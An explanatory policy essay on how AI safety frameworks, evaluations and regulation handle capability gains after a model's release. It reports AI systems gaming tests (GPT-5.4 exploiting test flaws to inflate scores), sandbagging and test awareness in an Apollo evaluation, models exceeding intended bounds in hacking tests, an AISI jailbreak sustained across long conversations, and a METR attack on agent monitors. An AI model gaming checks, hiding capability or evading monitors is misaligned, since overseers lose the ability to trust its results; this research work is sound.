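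OpenAI had expected to need new rules for Critical models, but it had to make its first decision about one without them. On 1 September 2026, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient under the existing text. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had stated only an expectation.

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It already isolates and monitors its research more strictly, but until it writes these measures into a framework, it can withdraw them without amending anything. A revised framework could also remove existing duties, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will.

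A framework also depends on the people who carry it out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Widening and loosening

Companies often call their frameworks living documents, a phrase that can describe revisions that widen a commitment or loosen it. A revision widens a commitment if it requires the company to respond to a danger or a source of capability that the old text ignored. It loosens a commitment if it lets the company do less about something the old text already covered. One can tell which has happened by comparing what the old and new texts would require of the company after a single event, such as an outsider's scaffold doubling a model's success rate.

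Many revisions do both.

| Revision | What it widened | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Doubled the interval between tests; dropped the sixfold safety buffer; no longer promised to protect less capable models against distillation |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance |
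| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covered changes in access, such as opening a model to fine-tuning, and important internal agents | Stopped tracking persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacks them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Required regular reports on every public model and on riskier internal ones; added a threshold for sabotage | Dropped the promise to pause; made stronger security a recommendation |
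| Anthropic, July 2026 | Required the company to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report | Excluded some AI-driven progress from the research threshold; narrowed the group of staff who must receive unredacted reports |

*Selected revisions, sorted by their effect on what the company must do.*

Most of the revisions in the table that widen a commitment add a new danger or more reporting, and far fewer cover new sources of capability. The clearest example of the latter is OpenAI's coverage of fine-tuning access, which depends on OpenAI's own decision to open the model. No revision in the table created a duty to retest a released model because outsiders had found a better way to use it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest to such a duty, but the company has since replaced its testing interval with a reporting interval.

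Whether a revision loosens or improves a rule is sometimes open to dispute. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, it had just completed a round three days late. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The change loosened a schedule that the company had failed to meet. Given Anthropic's reason for the change, it was an improvement only if the later tests were more thorough.

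Anthropic's May 2025 revision is harder to defend as an improvement, because it narrowed the ASL-3 standard to exclude insiders in the same month that the company first applied the standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers it had in mind required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to provide than theft by an employee. That may be correct, but the revision still reduced what the standard required.

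In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons so that it covers less severe weapons but requires a more capable model. Version 3.0 had referred to AI that could "significantly help" a team cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the AI must be able to replace scarce expert knowledge across the whole process.

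People also disagree about the promise to pause. Anthropic removed this duty from the text, so by this test the change loosened the commitment. Karnofsky defends the change, arguing that the duty distorted the company's judgement and would not have led to a useful pause. If he is right, the change removed little protection, and the new reports may add some.

Legislators can also loosen rules. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops this prohibition and relies on disclosure, as California's law does.

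### Can a company change its framework quietly?

In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need the state to approve the change or find the justification convincing, so it could comply by writing that its competitors do less.

The European Code of Practice is stricter about revisions than California's rules. A signatory must give each update a version number and a date, explain how and why it changed the framework, and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days. It must also assess the framework at least once a year and keep it in line with the state of the art. The AI Office can therefore object if a revision falls below the Code's standard, whereas California officials can only check that the developer has explained the revision and follows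 the new text.

These rules would not have stopped version 3.0, which Anthropic published with its reasons. They may not apply to voluntary policies like this one at all. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, and it has a Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. OpenAI (2026) introduced its own compliance document in May and said the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If only the compliance document legally counts as a company's framework, the company could loosen its voluntary policy without justifying the change to California. No court has ruled on this yet.

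A company could instead use one document for both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, drawing on both the European Code and SB 53. But every additional promise in such a document could expose the company to a fine. With two documents, the company can promise more in the voluntary one, but the public then has to rely on the company's concern for its reputation to make it keep those promises.

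## Can testing and monitoring of models be made to cover later gains?

A developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, so it could commit to looking for the gains that its current tests miss. Goemans and colleagues suggest four ways to do this. Testers could measure what a realistic attacker would get out of a model, instead of searching for the limit of what the model can do. Developers could share the work with outsiders who have better tools or secret data. They could retest a released model when someone finds a new way to use it, and they could forecast how far it will improve beyond its test results. The paper gives each idea only a paragraph, but evaluators have since tried parts of all four.

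### What could an attacker with a given budget do?

Better tools can always raise a score, so Goemans and colleagues would have testers ask what an actor with given resources could achieve in a given time. To answer that, a tester can give a team $10,000 and a month, let it use any public tool, and record how far it gets.

The developer first has to describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists six attributes, taken from existing research on weapons and cyber threats: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Most of these affect how the test is designed. Money determines the token budget, for example, and skill determines whether the testers should fine-tune the model. The developer needs separate tests for a lone novice and a state laboratory, and the same model could pass one and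 fail the other.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that outside evaluators use the tools and budget that a capable user would, and that they match the attacker when they test safeguards. AISI did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to build a tool that kept a jailbreak working through long conversations. The jailbreak produced forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have missed how severe such an attack can become.

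A single serious hacking attempt costs little. In tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. At $10 a run, an attacker would then pay about $33 per success. Testers pay far more than attackers because they must run many tasks many times each.

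Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes cost per success as a guide to the right budget, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong failed attempts. An attacker who wants many cheap successes would choose the budget where this cost is lowest, but one who needs to break into a single difficult target might spend much more.

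Testers can also check whether they stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the last doubling of the token budget had added and converted it to a gain per tenfold increase. They called the remaining growth weak if that gain was below one percentage point. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. A framework could adopt a stopping rule like this instead of a fixed number of tokens, which would soon be out of date.

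Reporting has improved but is still uneven. AISI tests frontier models at several budgets, and OpenAI has published results showing GPT-5.5 did better on simulated attacks when its scaffold condensed old notes to save space. But in March 2026 AISI found that only some organisations disclosed the limits they had set.

Under the resource standard, developers still face the difficult judgement of how much effort to put into elicitation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considered putting in more effort than any attacker would, judged this probably too conservative, and left open how much is enough. An attacker's resources also change, so a test designed around a novice has to include every scaffold that novices can download.

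### Outside testers and restricted data

Partners can supply tools and data that a developer lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI worked together on alignment evaluations in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

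Partnerships matter most for restricted assets, because a developer cannot test its model with data it isn't allowed to see. A government could run the test on its own computers and share only the result. Goemans and colleagues warn that such results will be hard to generalise. A test with one agency's list of software flaws is weak evidence of what the model could do with another agency's data on pathogens.

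In the past year, developers have also begun to let outsiders work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have much the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

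On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

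Some safety researchers think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo did secure the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge its findings.

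Even with full access, these pilots would reveal little about gains after release, because they examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring inside the company, not what customers could build with a model already on sale. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to become continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and to cover more subjects over time. A permanent team could then test each important new scaffold on released models with the safeguards off, which few outsiders can do. Illinois' SB 315 will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor will check compliance with the law's requirements, and so may have no reason to examine a new scaffold unless the company's framework covers scaffolds.

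Stronger outside testing also has risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. Some of these tests deliberately use lowered safeguards, so every new partner also has to contain a less restricted model.

### When should a released model be tested again?

Developers could notice new techniques by watching public leaderboards, software repositories and forums, as the European Code suggests. Goemans and colleagues also propose that developers exchange intelligence about attackers. But neither the Code nor the current frameworks specify which public results must trigger a new test. A stricter rule could name these results in advance. For example, a developer might promise to repeat its hacking tests within 30 days if a public scaffold beat the developer's own best result on a chosen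 benchmark by five points.

Leaderboards would miss some important gains, because a scaffold that helps with office tasks may not help with hacking, and criminals do not publish their results. Evidence from real attacks can reveal some of these gains. In *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to estimate how much faster, wider and deeper AI made the attacks. If attackers were achieving more than the company's testers had thought possible, that would be a strong reason to test again. As with the espionage campaign, though, such evidence is available only after an attack has happened and the company has detected it.

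Outside evaluators already retest released models. AISI and Irregular's study of token budgets included models that had been on the market for some time. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. METR re-evaluated models after it expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software. These evaluators retested models to improve their measurements, not because a developer's framework required it.

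Among developers, Anthropic has the most regular process. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report ran to 186 pages. METR, an outside reviewer, checked the February edition in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers with that access could also ask whether the evidence on an older model still holds.

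Several researchers would go further and put an expiry date on test results. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls it "evidence decay" when a system's tools or surroundings change after approval. Monitoring can reveal the change, but staff won't know whether the approval still stands unless they decided beforehand which changes would cancel it.

*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register for this purpose. Each entry records a test result, the exact model, prompts, tools and memory behind it, and the decision that relies on it. It also has an owner, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date for the result. For claims with serious consequences, the entry must list events that would invalidate the evidence. A change affects only the results that depend on the altered part, so a new debugger could require another hacking test without casting doubt on a test of biological knowledge. This works best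 for a company that controls the whole system. A model developer doesn't know every customer's scaffold, so it would have to list events it can observe, such as published results.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites an aviation standard, DO-330, as a precedent because it specifies which changes require engineers to requalify a software tool. The paper recommends that AI governance documents list similar events that trigger a review, set a time limit and name someone responsible for the review, and it claims that no current instrument does all three. The European Code comes closer than this claim suggests, but it sets no fixed date on which an old result lapses if the provider judges that nothing material has changed.

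Developers may also make their own safety evidence obsolete as they improve their models. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. They noted that some abilities that would invalidate the argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make the model more useful, so the company has a reason to add them. They recommended that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

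### Forecasting what the tests miss

A developer can estimate the gains from more inference compute by running a model at several compute budgets, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of tokens brought a steady gain, which makes the calculation simple. AISI is developing methods to predict the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones.

However, the curve may not continue as expected. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models levelled off on expert-level mathematics while later ones generally kept improving, so a forecast based on last year's model could be too low for its successor. Runs with small token budgets also contain no successes on tasks that need tens of millions of tokens, so a forecast for those tasks has to assume that the pattern on easier ones continues.

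The developer also needs to predict prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives the same range but warns that the fall may slow. Cheap models that learned from larger ones tend to do particularly well on benchmarks, so their scores may exaggerate what they can do elsewhere.

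Much of the fall in price comes from new models that reach the old score more cheaply. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms, which leaves a factor of roughly two or three for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A developer estimating when its own unchanged model will become more dangerous should therefore expect a slower fall in price than a government estimating what an attacker can buy for $100.

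No comparable law exists for scaffolds or restricted assets. Researchers can measure how much known scaffolds help, but the next one could help much more. Goemans and colleagues accept that safety decisions cannot yet rely heavily on forecasts, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in forecasting.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model through its API in January. The figures here are invented. The company has decided that the model needs stronger safeguards if an attacker who spends $100 per attempt could complete 30% of a set of simulated break-ins. In testing, the model completes 10% at $10 per attempt and 22% at $100, so it passes. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 12 percentage points.

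Over the next year, the price of running the model falls steadily by 90%. Because success rises with the logarithm of spending, the attacker's success rate on a $100 budget goes up by about one percentage point a month. In May, someone publishes a scaffold that adds another five points.

| Date | What $100 buys, at the first January's prices | Success without the scaffold | Success with the scaffold |
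|---|---|---|---|
| January | $100 | 22% | Not yet available |
| May | $215 | 26% | 31% |
| July | $316 | 28% | 33% |
| September | $464 | 30% | 35% |
| Next January | $1,000 | 34% | 39% |

*Invented figures for one unchanged model. The threshold for stronger safeguards is 30%.*

If only prices fell, the January result would stop supporting the release decision in September. With the scaffold, it stops doing so in May, even though the developer made no mistake in its original test and the weights have not changed.

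With a safety margin, the developer would have made allowance before release for a year of falling prices. It could have lowered the pass mark from 30% to 18%, or kept the mark at 30% and tested with $1,000 per attempt. The model would have failed either way, and the developer would have added the safeguards in January. To allow for the scaffold as well, it would have had to lower the pass mark to 13%. Larger margins protect against more surprises, but they also restrict more models that would have been safe without the restrictions.

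An expiry date would have let the company release the model with ordinary safeguards for a limited time. Dividing the remaining margin of eight points by the expected gain of one point a month gives eight months, and a cautious company might choose six. The company would then have tested again in July, at the new prices and with the new scaffold, and found a success rate of 33%. That test would have come two months late, so the company would also need a rule to test earlier when a new public scaffold appears.

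The date depends heavily on the forecast. If prices fell fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, the model would reach the threshold after about eleven months, and if they fell threefold, after about seventeen. If prices fell tenfold but each tenfold increase in spending added 24 points instead of 12, it would take four months. An expiry date also does little unless something happens when it passes. The company could promise to apply the stronger safeguards automatically on that date unless a new test showed they were unnecessary, which would give it a reason to test on time.

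The $100 limit also understates the danger from an attacker who can pay for several attempts. If attempts were independent, ten with a 22% chance each would give a 92% chance of at least one success. They often aren't independent, because a target that notices the first attack may block the next, and models fail some tasks every time. Still, the test should be based on the attacker's total budget as well as the cost of one attempt.

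### Models that recognise tests

Larger budgets and repeated tests help only if the model does its best. A model that suspects a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to the model that high scores could lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when the test left out the suggestion. It may have answered honestly because it thought this was a test of honesty.

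Sandbagging would undermine all four extensions. If a model held back in tests at every budget, the curve would be too low throughout, a forecast would carry the error forward, and a retest could repeat it. Google DeepMind suggests that active elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, helps reveal abilities a model hides. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI has let METR and Apollo do since GPT-5. After release, developers can check whether customers regularly get better results than the testers did, which would show a fault in the test.

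Other test results are too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and when METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. More attempts may give a model more chances to cheat, so testers who allow more attempts also need to look more closely at how the model succeeded.

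### What can a developer do once it finds a gain?

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has many ways to respond to later gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists checks on users' identities, different levels of access for different customers, filters on requests and answers, and limits on what a model can connect to. The developer can match the remedy to the source of the gain. It could cap the tokens a customer may use on one task, stop offering fine-tuning, or reserve hacking work for verified security professionals. If none of this is enough, it can withdraw the model.

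Each remedy also affects legitimate users, and some are easy to evade. For instance, an attacker could stay under a token cap by dividing a large job among several accounts. Withdrawing one model achieves little if another can do the same work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI from July 2026, concludes that the ability to carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended company network without human help is no longer limited to a few closed models.

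A developer that has published a model's weights has none of these options, and protections built into the weights offer limited help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training, and a small set of data may restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, but users can supply it later in a prompt or through fine-tuning.

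An expiry date therefore can't protect people from an open-weight model as it can from one offered only through an API. In the worked example, falling prices alone would bring the model to 46% after two years if the pattern continued, and the developer could no longer require any safeguards. The margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use the weights, which could be many years. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by offering the model through an API first, watching what people build with it for several months and only then deciding whether to publish the weights. If a gain appears after publication, the developer can still tell software makers and governments what the model can now do, so that they can strengthen the systems it might be used to attack.

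## What could be regulated besides the model?

A developer can do little about a model that runs on someone else's computers or inside someone else's software. Other organisations may be better placed to act, such as the firm that built the software or the cloud company that rents out the chips. Goemans and colleagues sort the alternatives to model-level rules into four groups.

| What the rules apply to | Who carries the duty | Later gains they could catch |
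|---|---|---|
| The company | A large AI developer | Any gain that the company makes or discovers |
| The system | The builder of a product that goes well beyond its base model | Scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning |
| The agent | The organisation that runs it | Scaffolds, and the effects of many agents working together |
| The cloud | The supplier of computing power | Extra inference compute, including for open-weight models on rented chips |

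*Four alternatives to rules for models.*

None of the four suits restricted assets well, so Goemans and colleagues fall back on monitoring and partnerships with national security agencies.

### Rules for the whole company

A company-level rule applies to a firm because of its size or spending, regardless of which models it trains. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. American regulators have long supervised banks and insurers as companies, in part because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems.

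Ball and Ramakrishnan's best example is o1, OpenAI's reasoning model released in September 2024. Many people had expected a much larger model than GPT-4. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to teach a model to think before answering, and a far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. A trigger based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both models. Caputo also argued in 2025 that law built on pre-training would have to change.

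A spending trigger also avoids some awkward questions about what counts as training compute. Suppose a developer uses a very large model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a smaller model. Under a compute trigger, legislators would have to decide whether any of the larger model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total, and two states could decide differently. Accountants would still have to settle which spending counts as AI research, but they have more practice with such questions.

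Company-level duties can also cover work that never leads to a product. A rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face incident, whereas a rule triggered by release would not have applied because the model was not for sale. To address capabilities gained after release, Goemans and colleagues suggest that a company could require an extra review before it offers a model with extended reasoning or releases a scaffold that unlocks unexpected abilities.

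But a trigger only determines who is covered, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the duties open. If a small software firm builds a powerful scaffold around a developer's model, the firm spends too little to be covered, and the developer has to respond only if its duties include monitoring what customers build. Company-level rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models and to development spread across many small groups. Rules that take the form of a licence may protect large companies from competition or become mere paperwork.

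### Rules for systems built on a model

System-level rules would put the duty on that software firm. Goemans and colleagues would reserve such rules for products that are significantly more capable than their base models, such as an outside company's coding assistant or general-purpose agent. They see little use in asking the makers of language-learning apps or customer-service bots to follow frontier safety practices. The builder of a significantly more capable system knows that system's tools best, so it could test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as model developers do now, especially if the system is meant for coding, cybersecurity or AI research.

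Regulating scaffolded systems would cover gains from scaffolding more directly than Europe's one-third rule, which ignores scaffolds. But a regulator would have to find the few systems that matter among a very large number. It would need to know how much each scaffold adds, which depends on the baseline used for comparison, as the very different results of METR and Starace show. A company could choose a strong baseline to make its product look unremarkable. A system's status would also change over time, since the next base model might do unaided what today's model needs the scaffold to do.

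A builder would also need help from the model's developer. Goemans and colleagues suggest detailed model cards, which are published descriptions of a model and its test results. These would explain each test's purpose and limits. The builder would then know whether the developer had already tried a similar scaffold.

The same division of work could apply to robots. When a company connects a model to sensors and motors, a jailbreak that once produced harmful text could cause an injury. Goemans and colleagues call the added ability "embodiment gain" and propose that the developer and the hardware manufacturer share responsibility for it.

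System-level rules work best against companies with a product to sell. If a hobbyist publishes a scaffold for free, there may be nobody able to carry out a safety assessment, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different concern, that regulating how people use AI could increase compliance costs, deter customers from adopting it, and so hold back the developers.

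### Rules for agents

A bank that uses an AI agent to repair its network can limit the harm without knowing exactly how capable the agent is, by giving it access to test servers but not to the payment system. If a new scaffold then doubles the agent's hacking ability, the agent still lacks permission to touch customers' money. The bank, as the organisation running the agent, would have the duty to set and enforce these limits.

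Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) sets out a fairly complete version of this idea. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Software outside the model would enforce the limits and keep records that others could verify. For high-consequence systems, Microsoft also wants a "safety brake", an external control that can pause, isolate or shut down an agent.

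These rules work better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A criminal will not restrict their own agent, although a bank could refuse connections from agents with no recognised owner. The software that enforces the rules also has to be secure, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Groups of agents can also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can assess these risks by testing one model in isolation, and they call for tests with many agents at once. They also worry about wide use of the same few models. A subtle flaw in one model could appear in thousands of companies at once, and trading agents that react to one another could turn a small market fall into a large one. Setting permissions for each agent would not prevent this, since every agent might be acting within its limits.

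### Rules for cloud providers

Only cloud rules, of the four, could reach someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a large scale. That person needs many chips and will often have to rent them. A cloud company could check who its customers are and look for signs that they are using inference compute for an attack.

How much the company can see depends on what it sells. If it hosts the model as a managed service, it can scan requests automatically and keep logs only when there is a strong indication of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If it only rents out the hardware, the customer's activity is much harder to inspect. Confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's owner while the chips process it, can hide that activity completely. Goemans and colleagues think advances in this technology might one day let a provider check for misuse without exposing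 everything else, but they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

The provider could instead watch only how much computation a customer uses. This may help detect tasks such as finding software flaws, which benefit from a lot of inference, but a thousand of AISI's hacking runs would cost only about $10,000, an unremarkable bill for a business. Goemans and colleagues are also unsure whether misuse would stand out. They would prefer that a provider look at selected logs only if it saw both suspicious content and a surge in computation from a customer that was not, say, a verified security firm.

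Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Ansari adds that a provider can vet a customer who books thousands of chips for a training run much more easily than it can vet the senders of many small, automated requests.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models at inference. Fifteen are rated "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that it would work as regulation. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

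Ansari then considered who might try to defeat each mechanism. The favourable ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, since it could, for example, lie about which model it was using. The ratings also assume a major commercial provider, so they are of little use for judging how the mechanisms would work for models on private computers. Cloud rules could therefore begin fairly soon with ordinary customers of large providers, but would be least effective against the most capable attackers.

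### Is it too early?

Critics can cite these difficulties as reasons not to adopt the alternatives. Regulators have few experts, and four new sets of rules would spread them thinly. Oversight is already fragmented. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that they differ in what they govern and how quickly companies must report incidents. If all four alternatives were adopted, one hacking agent could create duties for the model's developer, the firm that built the scaffold, the bank that used the agent and the cloud company that hosted it, and each might assume that another had done the testing.

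Goemans and colleagues concede that some of their proposals may prove unworkable. But they argue that if governments wait until model-level rules have clearly failed, they will have nothing ready to replace or support those rules. The EU's experience supports this argument. The EU took more than five years to pass the AI Act and start enforcing its duties on model providers. A government that began work on cloud rules after a disaster could expect a similar delay.

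But this argument supports preparing rules, not necessarily putting all of them into effect now. Companies can give agents narrow permissions today, at modest cost and without intruding on anyone's privacy. Governments could also fund tests of how much scaffolds add to a model's capabilities, since they would need the results before regulating scaffold builders. The case for scanning customers' work in the cloud is much weaker until someone shows that scanning can distinguish attackers from security researchers.

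### The federal FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House referred it to committee on 23 July. A revised version followed in November, so some of the July provisions may have changed.

The July bill follows Ball and Ramakrishnan only in part. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and "very large" ones, which have spent at least $10 billion. Both must also pass a revenue test. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a firm that spent $10 billion on scaffolds and smaller models would have no duties. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for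 AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the law to developers of smaller models if better algorithms or more inference made those models dangerous.

The bill improves on SB 53 in how it treats changes after release. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples include releasing the weights, opening the model to fine-tuning or adding a feature. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria, whereas in California each large developer writes its own. But a developer would have to publish a new report only after changing something itself, so a scaffold built by someone else would not trigger one.

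Independent assessment is a more promising route. Under the bill, each very large developer would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety work continuously and report at least every six months. The assessor would see unredacted records, and could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. If a public scaffold doubled a released model's hacking ability, the assessor could investigate without waiting for the next release. The bill does not expressly require the assessor to look for such scaffolds, so whether it did would depend largely on the regulations and its initiative.

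According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also require an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if it was already on sale. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal possible after a new finding. An order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

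In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law this clause targets. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, which might let them write rules for agents or some systems.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

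### Proposals from California, Microsoft and Anthropic's chief executive

California's 18 November announcement concerned mandatory safety standards and stronger oversight. Such standards would go further than SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own standards. They would cover capabilities gained after release only if they also applied between releases, for example by requiring a new assessment when an outsider publishes a much better scaffold. A federal law like the July bill could prevent the state from adding that requirement.

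Microsoft's December paper combines both approaches. It proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which, like any pre-release test, can miss capabilities gained afterwards. But it also argues that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone", and it assigns responsibilities to companies throughout the supply chain. Besides its rules for agents, it would have providers identify anyone who obtains frontier-scale computing power or special access to high-risk abilities, and keep checking whether those customers' activity suggests serious misuse. This could catch an attacker who gained new abilities through extra inference or an unusual scaffold, provided that the attacker used a company's service.

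Microsoft would have to carry out many of these checks itself, because it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. That makes the offer more credible, but the rules might also suit Microsoft better than smaller competitors, which would have to pay for the same checks from lower revenue. The paper recommends that governments agree on a common minimum so that criminals cannot move to the country with the weakest checks.

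The first two of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation mainly add checks before release. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

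His third principle would give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to every frontier company. Like the assessors in the FRONTIER Act, they could examine a released model at any time if their mandate allowed it. The fourth, a speed limit on using new models to build better ones, applies to gains made inside the company, not to what customers do.

The fifth principle is a limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Its effect on gains made after release would depend on what regulators measured. If they measured the best complete systems, including scaffolds and large amounts of inference compute, a sudden improvement in any of these would count towards the limit. If they measured only newly trained models, developers could train new models more slowly while the systems built on existing ones kept improving.

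Amodei also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips or using foreign data centres remotely. He presents this as a way to slow AI safely without losing the lead to China, but it would restrict inference as well as training, since both need chips. Stopping remote use would also require cloud providers to know where their customers are.

### Reducing harm whoever has the capability

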